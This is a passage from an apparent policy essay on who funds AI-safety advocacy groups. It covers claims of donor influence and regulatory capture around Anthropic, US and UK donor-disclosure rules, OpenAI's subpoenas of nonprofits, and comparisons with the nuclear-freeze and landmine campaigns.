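| PauseAI US | Protests and local groups | $440,000 budget | One year |

The PauseAI US figure comes from *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations that scolds effective altruists for following AI "like a spectator sport". Gates argues more calmly that grassroots groups, whether charities or 501(c)(4)s, have received very little funding compared with the rest of AI safety, and may be the most underfunded part of the field given how urgent the work is. Scarcity also makes groups timid, because an organiser who expects the money to run out in three months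 won't plan a national campaign.

The funding gap between research and protest groups doesn't show that the money is in the wrong place. Research needs salaries and computing time, while much of a protest group's labour is unpaid. Donors would also want to know what another $100,000 would achieve, and a movement whose largest march drew 300 people can't yet tell them with much confidence. But a group that is always close to running out of money can hardly produce years of results.

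Tax law explains part of the imbalance, because private foundations can pay for research much more easily than for appeals asking the public to write to Congress. It can't explain all of it, because gifts to Public First Action aren't tax-deductible either, and it raised more than 130 times what PauseAI Global had spent. Large donors evidently prefer funding elections and research to funding protest, and that preference shapes the movement even if they never tell a grantee what to say.

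### The case that funders are in control

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, made the most forceful version of the accusation in a post on X. He wrote that Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. In his account, the same fortune supports METR, which evaluates AI models, as well as groups that warn about AI and journalists who report the warnings, but the public thinks they are all independent of one another. He argues that their warnings create demand for regulation, which gives the evaluators more power, and that as Anthropic grows, its rising share price provides more money to fund such warnings.

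Bass's figures for the shares imply a fifteenfold rise, which is plausible because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to nearly $1 trillion by September 2026.

The last step in the argument is that regulation would help Anthropic, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety auditors that a new competitor can't. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control.

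On 17 September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). It had already criticised Encode and the Secure AI Project for their links to the left. On 21 September Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described AI companies, donors, evaluators and subsidised journalists as a self-reinforcing system. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as censorship and fears that the people who once policed social media will now decide what AI may tell the public.

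### What is documented

Some funders, AI companies and campaign groups have close personal and professional ties. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic, according to Curi. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and the project's policy director also used to work there. The project doesn't publicly disclose its donors, the Washington Examiner found.

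The network also includes journalism that readers may take as neutral. Tarbell publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future was "in dire straits" before the election. Federal filings support their main point about the group's fundraising, but readers should know that a non-profit close to one side published the story.

None of these facts shows that a donor gave instructions. "Allies" can mean shareholders, former colleagues or people who simply agree with Anthropic. Bass goes further and says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but he describes a foundation that owns Anthropic shares and funds other organisations, which may be a conflict of interest but isn't a salary.

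Foundation for Freedom Online's leading example is also weak evidence about Anthropic, because it concerns Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who proposed ways to limit Donald Trump's Facebook posts in 2021 and later advised a programme run by OpenAI. The foundation notes in the same article that RAND, a research organisation that works with METR, gets more than half its funding from the US government, which doesn't fit the idea that all the money comes from one source.

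Some critics have also inflated the sums. The *New York Post* reported the Bull Moose Project's claim that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the *Post*'s story "deceptive". Only $611 million of the total, about a tenth, went to the candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations that the story was about. The total also included Coefficient Giving's grants for unrelated work such as malaria prevention.

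The evidence that regulation protects Anthropic is mixed. California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements, so it places almost no burden on a new competitor. Stricter proposals could protect established companies more. For example, a rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model would be very hard to meet for anyone who lets the public download their models, which Anthropic doesn't do.

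Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, is stronger evidence for the critics. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction seriously and did not want regulation to fail, thought the draft overrode so much state law that it might be no better than passing nothing. The draft also led to a public exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, who now works for Encode. Anthropic may well want rules that suit it, but that doesn't mean the campaigners want the same rules.

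### The replies

Foundations can say that they don't give campaigns orders, and the tax on grants earmarked for lobbying gives them a reason not to. But a grant agreement can't rule out informal pressure. A campaign director who needs a foundation to renew a grant next year may decide, without being asked, not to criticise a company that the foundation's founder part-owns.

The campaigns also have several funders. Guardrails Alliance gets money from two unions and from technology workers, the Future of Life Institute received a gift from Buterin, and PauseAI's French chapter has paying members. The funding is less varied than it appears, because Tallinn's money reaches the field by several routes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost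 80% of their value within two years.

Chen treats a funder's shareholding as a budgeting risk, while Bass thinks it leads grantees to keep quiet to protect the share price. Bass's explanation is unconvincing because one small non-profit can do little to the value of a trillion-dollar company, so its silence would gain the funder almost nothing. Grantees' fear of offending the funder is a more believable motive.

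A third reply is that many of these groups ask for things that would cost their donors a lot of money. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all want to stop the development of superintelligence, and investors value Anthropic highly in part because they expect its models to keep improving. A donor who only wanted to protect Anthropic shares would be foolish to fund a campaign to ban the company's future products. Tallinn and Moskovitz could still have mixed motives. A donor may sincerely fear AI, own part of the company he thinks most careful, and be slow to notice its faults.

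People who move from Anthropic to its evaluators sometimes criticise it too. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he wrote that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. METR has also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports.

### The statement against Anthropic

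On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

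Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The organisation was less direct about its role at first, and began its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by saying it had "joined" a coalition.

The signatures count against Bass's view. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $9 million in 2022 and 2023. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, yet the institute's chair and president both signed. So did the heads of ControlAI, PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, Humans in Control and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They chose the moment when bad publicity could do Anthropic's shareholders the most harm. The company went on to raise more than $81 billion at a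 valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the signatories couldn't have known the sale would go so well.

People who oppose most AI regulation also signed the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that one was Guillaume Verdon, who promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. That movement wants AI developed as fast as possible. He and PauseAI can both object to Anthropic's lobbying, though for opposite reasons.

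A suspicious reader could also use the list to argue that the statement was an attack by a competitor. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Like Bass's argument, this one would rest on real connections and a motive the critic has assumed.

The website displays about 90 of the signatories. The leaders of Encode, the Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action aren't among them. Public First Action takes money directly from Anthropic, and Brad Carson leads both it and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it is reasonable to suspect those two groups of deferring to a donor. But these groups also need Anthropic's help to pass moderate bills, which would give them a reason to be tactful even without a donation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance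 for Secure AI isn't on the displayed list either, even though his group had asked a court five days earlier to stop Anthropic from developing new models.

The statement therefore disproves the claim that the whole movement is unable to attack Anthropic, but the company's money may still have made particular groups less critical of it. Public First Action is the group most worth watching for this, because Anthropic has supplied a large share of its known funding and has a direct interest in the laws the group seeks.

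### The donors on the other side

The super PAC Leading the Future would do worse than most of the campaigns on Bass's test. Axios found that it raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The firm invests in AI companies and the super PAC wants lighter rules for them, so the group's demands match its donors' interests almost exactly. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter limits on political money, puts Anthropic in the same category as these investors. It argues that a few very rich companies and people, whichever AI policy they prefer, are drowning out ordinary voters.

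That match doesn't prove insincerity. Marc Andreessen argued publicly against restraints on technology for years before he funded Leading the Future, and Moskovitz funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Critics who accept long-held belief as an explanation for one should accept it for the other.

Leading the Future's donors are publicly known, but those of Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by Sacks, are not. In April 2026 Innovation Council Action was planning to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, then use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. A senator with a low score would have no way to find out whether AI companies were paying for all of the operation or none of it.

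Critics of the group and critics of Anthropic should be equally careful. Sacks's support may be only an endorsement, and secrecy alone doesn't show that a company is directing the scorecard. The Secure AI Project and Public First Action's unnamed donors raise the same difficulty. Anyone who is suspicious of undisclosed money supporting Trump's agenda needs a reason to consider it harmless when it supports safety rules.

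### How to tell influence from agreement

A group and its donor can say similar things because the donor chose a group that already shared its views, or because the group follows the donor's wishes in return for money. To tell which, researchers need to see whether the group's positions change when its funding changes.

The simplest evidence of whether a funder steers a campaign is timing. If a group opposed pre-emption for two years, took a large gift from a company that wanted it and then dropped its opposition, there would be good reason to suspect that the gift changed its position. If its position was the same before and after the gift, shared belief would better explain why the group and the company agreed. The demands of ControlAI and PauseAI have changed little since 2023, so this test gives little reason to suspect that funders steer them.

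Private documents could show more directly whether funders steer campaigns. An email in which a foundation asked to see a draft, or threatened not to renew a grant, would be much stronger evidence than any diagram of connections. OpenAI sought such documents in 2025, when it subpoenaed Encode partly to find out whether Elon Musk was behind the group. Encode said Musk didn't fund it.

Researchers could also collect every public statement that 20 groups made about Anthropic and OpenAI over several years, count the criticisms, and note when each group gained or lost a grant from a donor with Anthropic shares. Suppose a group criticised each company ten times a year before the grant, and afterwards criticised OpenAI ten times and Anthropic three. That drop would suggest influence, particularly if several groups showed it and Anthropic's conduct hadn't improved. Comparing each group with its own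 past matters because a donor who likes Anthropic will tend to choose groups that already like it.

Several signatories of the November statement run organisations that depend on grants, and over the next year donors with a stake in Anthropic will decide whether to support them. If these organisations lose funding while similar groups that stayed silent keep theirs, Bass's suspicion will have much better support than it has now.

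## When donors' names become public

Testing whether money influences a campaign requires knowing who gave it and when. American charities and 501(c)(4) groups disclose the most about their finances in their annual tax return, Form 990, which shows how much a group raised, spent and paid its leaders. Groups list large donors on an attachment, Schedule B, but the public copy omits their names.

### What the returns show

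A group generally lists everyone who gave it $5,000 or more during the year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), charities with broad public support need only list donors who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions. A charity that raised $700,000 would list gifts above $14,000, and one that raised $10 million, gifts above $200,000. Donors below these thresholds aren't listed even on the copy that goes to the tax authority.

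Charities must tell the IRS who their listed donors are. A 501(c)(4) writes "N/A" in place of each name, but must keep the names and provide them if the IRS asks. In both cases the public can see the size of each listed gift, unless that would identify the donor. A schedule without names is still useful because it can show whether a group received $20 million in one gift or in 200 gifts of $100,000.

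Private foundations' donor schedules are open to the public, and their returns list the grants they made. A researcher can therefore find some of a campaign's donors by searching foundations' returns. Some funders, including Coefficient Giving, also publish their grants on their websites.

This method misses people who give directly from their own bank accounts or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) explains that the charity reports how many such funds it holds and how much they gave in total. The charity doesn't report which donor recommended which grant. Most groups that normally take in $50,000 a year or less don't have to file a full return, so many local protest groups leave almost no financial record.

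The returns also arrive late. A group whose financial year ends in December must file by the following May and can get an automatic extension to November. The return covering a gift received in January 2026 might not appear until November 2027, 22 months after the gift and a year after the election.

| Document | Does the public see donors' names? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's Form 990 | No, only the size of large gifts | Up to 10½ months after the year ends |
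| 501(c)(4)'s Form 990 | No, only the size of large gifts | Up to 10½ months after the year ends |
| Private foundation's return | Yes, and the grants it made | Up to 10½ months after the year ends |
| Super PAC report | Yes, above $200 a year | Every month or quarter, and around elections |
| British company accounts | Not required | 9 months after the year ends |
| British charity accounts | Not generally required | 10 months after the year ends |

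Super PACs report much sooner, but donors can still stay anonymous until after the vote. As International Business Times UK describes in *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs*, a new super PAC can register a few weeks before an election and spend without limit before its first donor report is due. The wait for donors' names is shorter with established super PACs. In 2026, their last reports before the November election covered donations only up to 14 October, so voters couldn't see who gave in the final three weeks.

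### The rule of 2020

Until July 2018, 501(c)(4) groups also had to send the IRS their large donors' names. The tax code required this only of charities, but an IRS regulation had extended it to other exempt groups. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the IRS dropped the requirement because it said it didn't need the names to do its job, and collecting them cost the groups money, took up staff time on redaction and risked accidental disclosure.

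Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, sued, and a federal court set the change aside in July 2019 because the IRS had not first invited public comment. The judge left the agency free to make the same change again. The IRS proposed it that September, received 8,387 comments and made it final on 28 May 2020.

The public had never had a right to see these names, so it lost nothing under the rule, but the IRS's own checks became harder. For example, foreigners may not pay for American election campaigns, but an official who sees "N/A" beside a $5 million gift has to ask the group to find out whether the donor lives abroad. Alliance for Justice's *Does your 501(c)(4) have to disclose its donors on Schedule B* noted that these groups could now campaign on issues, and to some extent on candidates, without telling the IRS who funded them.

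### Following $5.5 million

In April 2026 Transformer reported that Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Suppose a donor gives Public First Action $1 million for its general work. Public First Action then gives $1 million to Jobs and Democracy, its Democratic super PAC, which spends the money on adverts. Jobs and Democracy must list Public First Action as the donor in its next report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the report will not include the original donor's name. Public First Action's own tax return for the year will list the original $1 million gift as coming from "N/A".

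Transformer could at least rule out Anthropic as the source of the $5.5 million. Anthropic was the only donor Public First Action had disclosed, but it had given its $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections.

Anthropic's condition that its money not be spent on elections makes less practical difference than it seems to. If Public First Action has $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors without that condition, it can use Anthropic's money for polls, staff and public education and put the rest into super PACs. If it wanted to spend $20 million on that other work anyway, it would have had the same amount for elections without the condition.

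A 501(c)(4) can usually keep its donors anonymous, but if it buys its own adverts for or against federal candidates, it must name anyone who gave it more than $200 for the purpose of influencing federal elections. The law also forbids giving to a super PAC in someone else's name. If a donor told Public First Action to send $1 million on to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC, Jobs and Democracy would have to report that donor as the true source. A donor who supports Public First Action's work in general and lets its leaders decide how to spend the money can stay anonymous. Disclosure can therefore depend on instructions given in a letter or phone call, which outsiders rarely learn about. Nothing published so far suggests that Public First Action's donors gave instructions that would require their names to be disclosed.

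The sums grew quickly after April. The figures below cover money raised by 30 September 2026 and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which compile the super PACs' reports to the FEC.

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.24 million |
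| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None | $3.91 million |

Public First Action had by then given the three super PACs about $24.3 million, more than four times the amount reported in April. The three raised $34.1 million, but $4.35 million of that was transfers among themselves. About 82% of the remaining $29.7 million came from Public First Action. Anthropic's first gift can't have paid for any of that money. If the company's later gift carried the same condition, other donors supplied the whole $24.3 million, and the public doesn't know who they are.

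Donors who gave directly to the super PACs had no such privacy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and the donation was public by mid-July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). If he had given the same sum to Public First Action for its general work, the donation could have stayed private.

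### Asking others for transparency

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer found it ironic that the group hid its donors, and argued that disclosing them would serve a similar purpose to transparency in AI, because both let the public check what powerful organisations are doing. The criticism is more credible because Transformer's publisher is close to the AI safety movement, so the publication was criticising its own side.

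Public First Action also compared poorly with Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, which takes its money directly and names its donors in its reports. Leading the Future funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors that it doesn't disclose. But unlike Public First Action, Build American AI was not passing money to super PACs as of April.

Leading the Future's record has flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections even though he is one of the biggest donors. As a government contractor, the AI company Perplexity is barred from paying for federal campaigns, but a legally separate company called Perplex AI gave $100,000. In both cases, voters can still find the name and draw their own conclusions.

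Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was promoting the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That is a reason to raise money, but it doesn't explain why the donors should be anonymous. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard".

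Cohen is right that the practice is common. Before the 2024 election, Securing American Greatness, a non-profit founded by Trump's adviser Taylor Budowich, put more than $67 million into super PACs supporting Trump, according to Issue One's *Press releases*. Only two of its donors are known, and one of them, the telecommunications company Qualcomm, is known because it chose to report its $1 million gift. Budowich now leads Innovation Council Action, the group that planned to score members of Congress on AI. Being common doesn't make the practice good, however, and Public First Action asks AI companies to do better than their industry's usual standard.

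Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, hinted at a better defence when he told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given money (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Someone who works for OpenAI might well fear for their job if the company learned they were paying for adverts against candidates its president supports. But some employees have accepted that risk. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave the Public First super PAC $250,000 and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave it $5,000, according to Transformer. Fear of an employer is also a poor explanation for most of the $24.3 million, unless the employees who gave are very rich.

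### British accounts and voluntary lists

The public can learn even less about donors from British accounts than from American returns. Companies file annual accounts with Companies House, the national company register, but small companies can leave out their income and expenditure. Charities must publish a fuller account of what they raised and spent. They often name the foundations that fund particular projects, but the law doesn't generally require them to list their donors.

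Secure Future Research, ControlAI's British company, files under the company rules. The German parliament's lobby register records Secure Future Research's gift to ControlAI's American body, but not who gave the British company the money. Readers can therefore use the register to trace ControlAI's money only as far as an affiliate, as with Public First Action.

Groups can choose to publish more. A British campaign called Who Funds You? grades think tanks and campaign groups from A to E on how openly they name their funders. The New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank and charity, has an A. According to its *Accounts and funders*, it publishes the name of everyone who gives more than £5,000, and the amount.

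The foundation's list for its last financial year names 27 funders and the exact amount each gave. The Oak Foundation gave £1.7 million and the National Lottery Community Fund just over £1 million, together about 70% of the £3.9 million listed. An alphabetical list of names alone would have suggested a broad base of support and hidden how much the recipient foundation depends on these two funders.

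None of the AI campaigns faces much legal pressure to publish a list like this, and they vary in what they volunteer. The Future of Life Institute names Vitalik Buterin as the source of most of its money. In their appeals, PauseAI's leaders have disclosed what they spent in three years and the month their money would run out. Encode lists some of its funders on its website.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

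OpenAI tried to get its critics' donor lists through the courts. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company from converting to a for-profit structure, and in April 2025 OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of a campaign of attacks, including a "fake takeover bid". The counterclaims gave it a legal reason to look for people who had helped him. Between August and October it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, on at least seven non-profits. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identifies them as:

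- Encode
- the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the full list of nine requests, which went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates. It also asked for all documents about SB 53, California's AI safety bill, which legislators were still debating. OpenAI mentioned Musk's involvement in the bill only as one example of what those documents might cover.

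Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. He said Encode's funding was "not fully disclosed" and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually start with broad wording and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the backers might own stakes worth billions of dollars in the company's rivals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

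The suspicion had some basis, since Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which later funded Encode. That may be why OpenAI's requests mentioned the institute by name. But most of the institute's money came from Buterin, and Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that Encode's staff had never spoken to him. OpenAI also saw it as a clue that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

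Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and now opposed its restructuring, made the strongest objections. He wrote that non-profits often file such briefs without becoming parties to a case, and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. Three other subpoena recipients, the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, hadn't filed a brief in Musk's case but had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of harassment by Musk, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded.

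Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't paying him. His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. But OpenAI wanted all his documents about its governance, which he said amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those people had talked to him in confidence.

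The subpoenas burdened even groups that refused to comply. Encode, which had three full-time staff, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company and warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

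A magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover bid, but began to reconsider after seeing how much the company was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on 29 August the judge blocked further requests for evidence about the bid and any part Meta had played in it. The ruling dealt with OpenAI's wider search for evidence and didn't settle whether Encode had to name its donors.

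Encode refused to hand over any documents, and OpenAI had not responded by October, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Kwon then said that the period for gathering evidence was over. In May 2026, *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that a judge had dismissed Musk's case.

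OpenAI would have had a much better case if it had asked only about Musk and his companies. Instead, it asked for every donor and every document about a bill it wanted to weaken, which made Calvin's charge of intimidation hard to dismiss. Its stated interest in transparency was also selective, because Build American AI, which promotes the kind of federal rules OpenAI prefers, keeps its donors secret.

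### Privacy and disclosure

American law protects donors partly because of what happened to civil rights activists. In the 1950s Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, the country's main Black civil rights organisation, and demanded its membership list. Members whose names became public had lost their jobs and been threatened with violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state couldn't have the list, because people who fear reprisals will stop joining.

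The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to send the state their Schedule Bs, with donors' names included, and had promised to keep them confidential. It then accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on a public website. The state rarely used the schedules to start investigations, and the Court struck down the rule as too broad for its purpose by six votes to three. A charity no longer had to prove that its own donors faced threats.

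Donors to AI campaigns may have similar, if milder, reasons to want privacy. Venable's *Disclosure of Donors on Form 990 Filings No Longer Required* (2018) points out that many people who give to a controversial cause don't want anyone to know, and that non-profits worry rivals will poach their supporters. Johnston's trouble with insurers shows that a dispute with a large AI company can be expensive. Naming an engineer who gives $6,000 to a group that criticises her employer could harm her more than it would benefit the public.

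The case for disclosure is strongest when the money is spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center argues that voters need to know where the money comes from because it can decide who runs, who wins and how the winners later vote. The Supreme Court has also treated elections differently. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend on campaigns, eight of the nine justices upheld rules that made spenders identify themselves and their donors.

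The NAACP's case concerned ordinary members in a state that wanted to destroy their organisation. Someone who gives $1 million to influence who sits in Congress has much more power than those members and usually much less to fear. A super PAC would have to name that donor if it received the money directly, so it is hard to see why the donor should get more privacy by sending it through a 501(c)(4).

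In 2022, Arizona's voters approved a law that separates the two kinds of donor. Groups that spend heavily on state campaigns must name the original source of gifts above $5,000, however many organisations the money has passed through. Before a group uses a gift for campaigning, it must warn the donor, who has 21 days to refuse and stay anonymous. A similar federal law would have let Public First Action withhold the names of people who paid only for its research and education. The group would have had to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million, or not spend their money on the election.

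## Comparison with campaigns on nuclear weapons, landmines, GM crops and autonomous weapons

Disputes about who secretly backs a campaign are much older than AI. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to create the American movement for a nuclear freeze, which had recently drawn about a million people onto the streets of New York. The freeze never became law. Campaigners against landmines and genetically modified (GM) crops got much more of what they wanted, while the campaign against autonomous weapons has worked for 13 years without winning a treaty.

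### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher who had worked at a peace institute in Stockholm, wrote the freeze proposal in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check on the other. Supporters therefore didn't have to argue that the United States should disarm first, and voters could understand the idea without knowing the different types of missile.

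Organisers began with local votes. In November 1980 most of the western Massachusetts towns that voted on a nuclear freeze backed it, including many that chose Reagan for president on the same day. More than 150 Vermont town meetings followed in March 1982. These votes had no legal force, but they showed members of Congress what their constituents thought. *Who set off the nuclear freeze?* (Harsch, 1982) reported that by that October the movement had pushed resolutions through many state legislatures and become a prominent cause in the large Protestant churches. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, credits religious activists with helping to create the campaign. Churches, liberal foundations and individual supporters funded the campaign.

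The New York march on 12 June 1982 was more than 3,000 times the size of PauseAI's largest. By the end of that year, voters had approved a nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states that held a ballot on it.

Congress moved more slowly. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after an election that had brought in more Democrats. The resolution was non-binding, and the Senate rejected it. Later in May the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. Some members evidently voted for both measures to please both the movement and the Pentagon. A campaign that counts legislators' signatures on a statement about superintelligence should likewise expect some signatories to vote for measures that conflict with it.

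The movement had more effect on Reagan. According to Harsch, Reagan's advisers had recognised by 1982 that only serious negotiations with Moscow would defuse the movement. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Four years later the two countries agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles.

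Sojourners says activists forced the administration to negotiate. The sociologist David Meyer is more cautious, calling the achievements of anti-nuclear movements "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort. Meyer's description fits the dates better, because the movement faded after Reagan's re-election in 1984 and the 1987 treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The gains also did not last. Politics Outdoors (2026), a blog about protest, notes that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of the danger, stood at four minutes to midnight in 1981 and now stands at 85 seconds, though it has come to reflect other dangers too.

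### What investigators found about Soviet influence

When a reporter asked Reagan in November 1982 for evidence of foreign involvement in the nuclear freeze campaign, he said there was "plenty of evidence", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. He said the Soviet Union liked the idea of a freeze because it was ahead in the arms race. He accepted that most supporters were sincere, but said foreign agents had helped instigate some of the big demonstrations, including the one in New York. Human Events' *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze* (1982) said critics of the charge had "egg on their faces". The conservative weekly expected the House Intelligence Committee to publish FBI testimony that would settle the matter.

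In December 1982 the House Intelligence Committee published an FBI account of real Soviet attempts to influence the peace movement. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the nuclear freeze campaign. In March 1983 Representative Bill Young, a Florida Republican, released an FBI report that reached much the same conclusion.

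By then the White House had retreated to a smaller claim. In *Presidential Press Conference*, a National Security Council memo, deGraffenreid (1983) recommended that Reagan say no more than he already had, arguing that the FBI's testimony about recent KGB instructions supported his "careful and limited statement that there is influence". That description did not fit Reagan's earlier remark that agents had helped to create the movement.

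The investigators treated influence and control as separate questions, and found that Moscow had tried to influence the movement but didn't run it. In current disputes about AI donors, critics often treat proof of a connection as proof of control. The freeze campaign could also defend itself by pointing to its millions of supporters, because it is very hard to believe that the KGB persuaded the voters of nine states. Most AI groups lack this defence, since a group with, say, ten staff and three funders can't point to millions of people who plainly made up their own minds.

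### Landmines and the Ottawa treaty

In October 1992 six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (*International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a history on the Nobel Prize website). Some of them treated people injured by mines or cleared mines. All six wanted a worldwide ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading anti-personnel mines. Most governments called this utopian, the campaign's coordinator recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999).

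Human Rights Watch gave the campaign against landmines money, professional organisation and access to decision-makers, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), a comparison of three disarmament campaigns. The campaigners' first difficulty was that armies considered mines lawful, defensive and indispensable. Data from field hospitals showed how many people mines maimed and in how many countries, and photographs showed the victims. Other studies found that mines had little effect on who won a war. Campaigners also compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which kill indiscriminately too. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique grafting, because it attaches a new prohibition to one that people already accept.

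The landmine campaign lobbied diplomats at UN talks on conventional weapons and published lists of the governments that supported or opposed a ban. It also won early measures from national governments. The United States stopped exporting mines, and Belgium became the first country to ban them. But the UN talks worked by consensus, and they ended in 1996 with weak restrictions.

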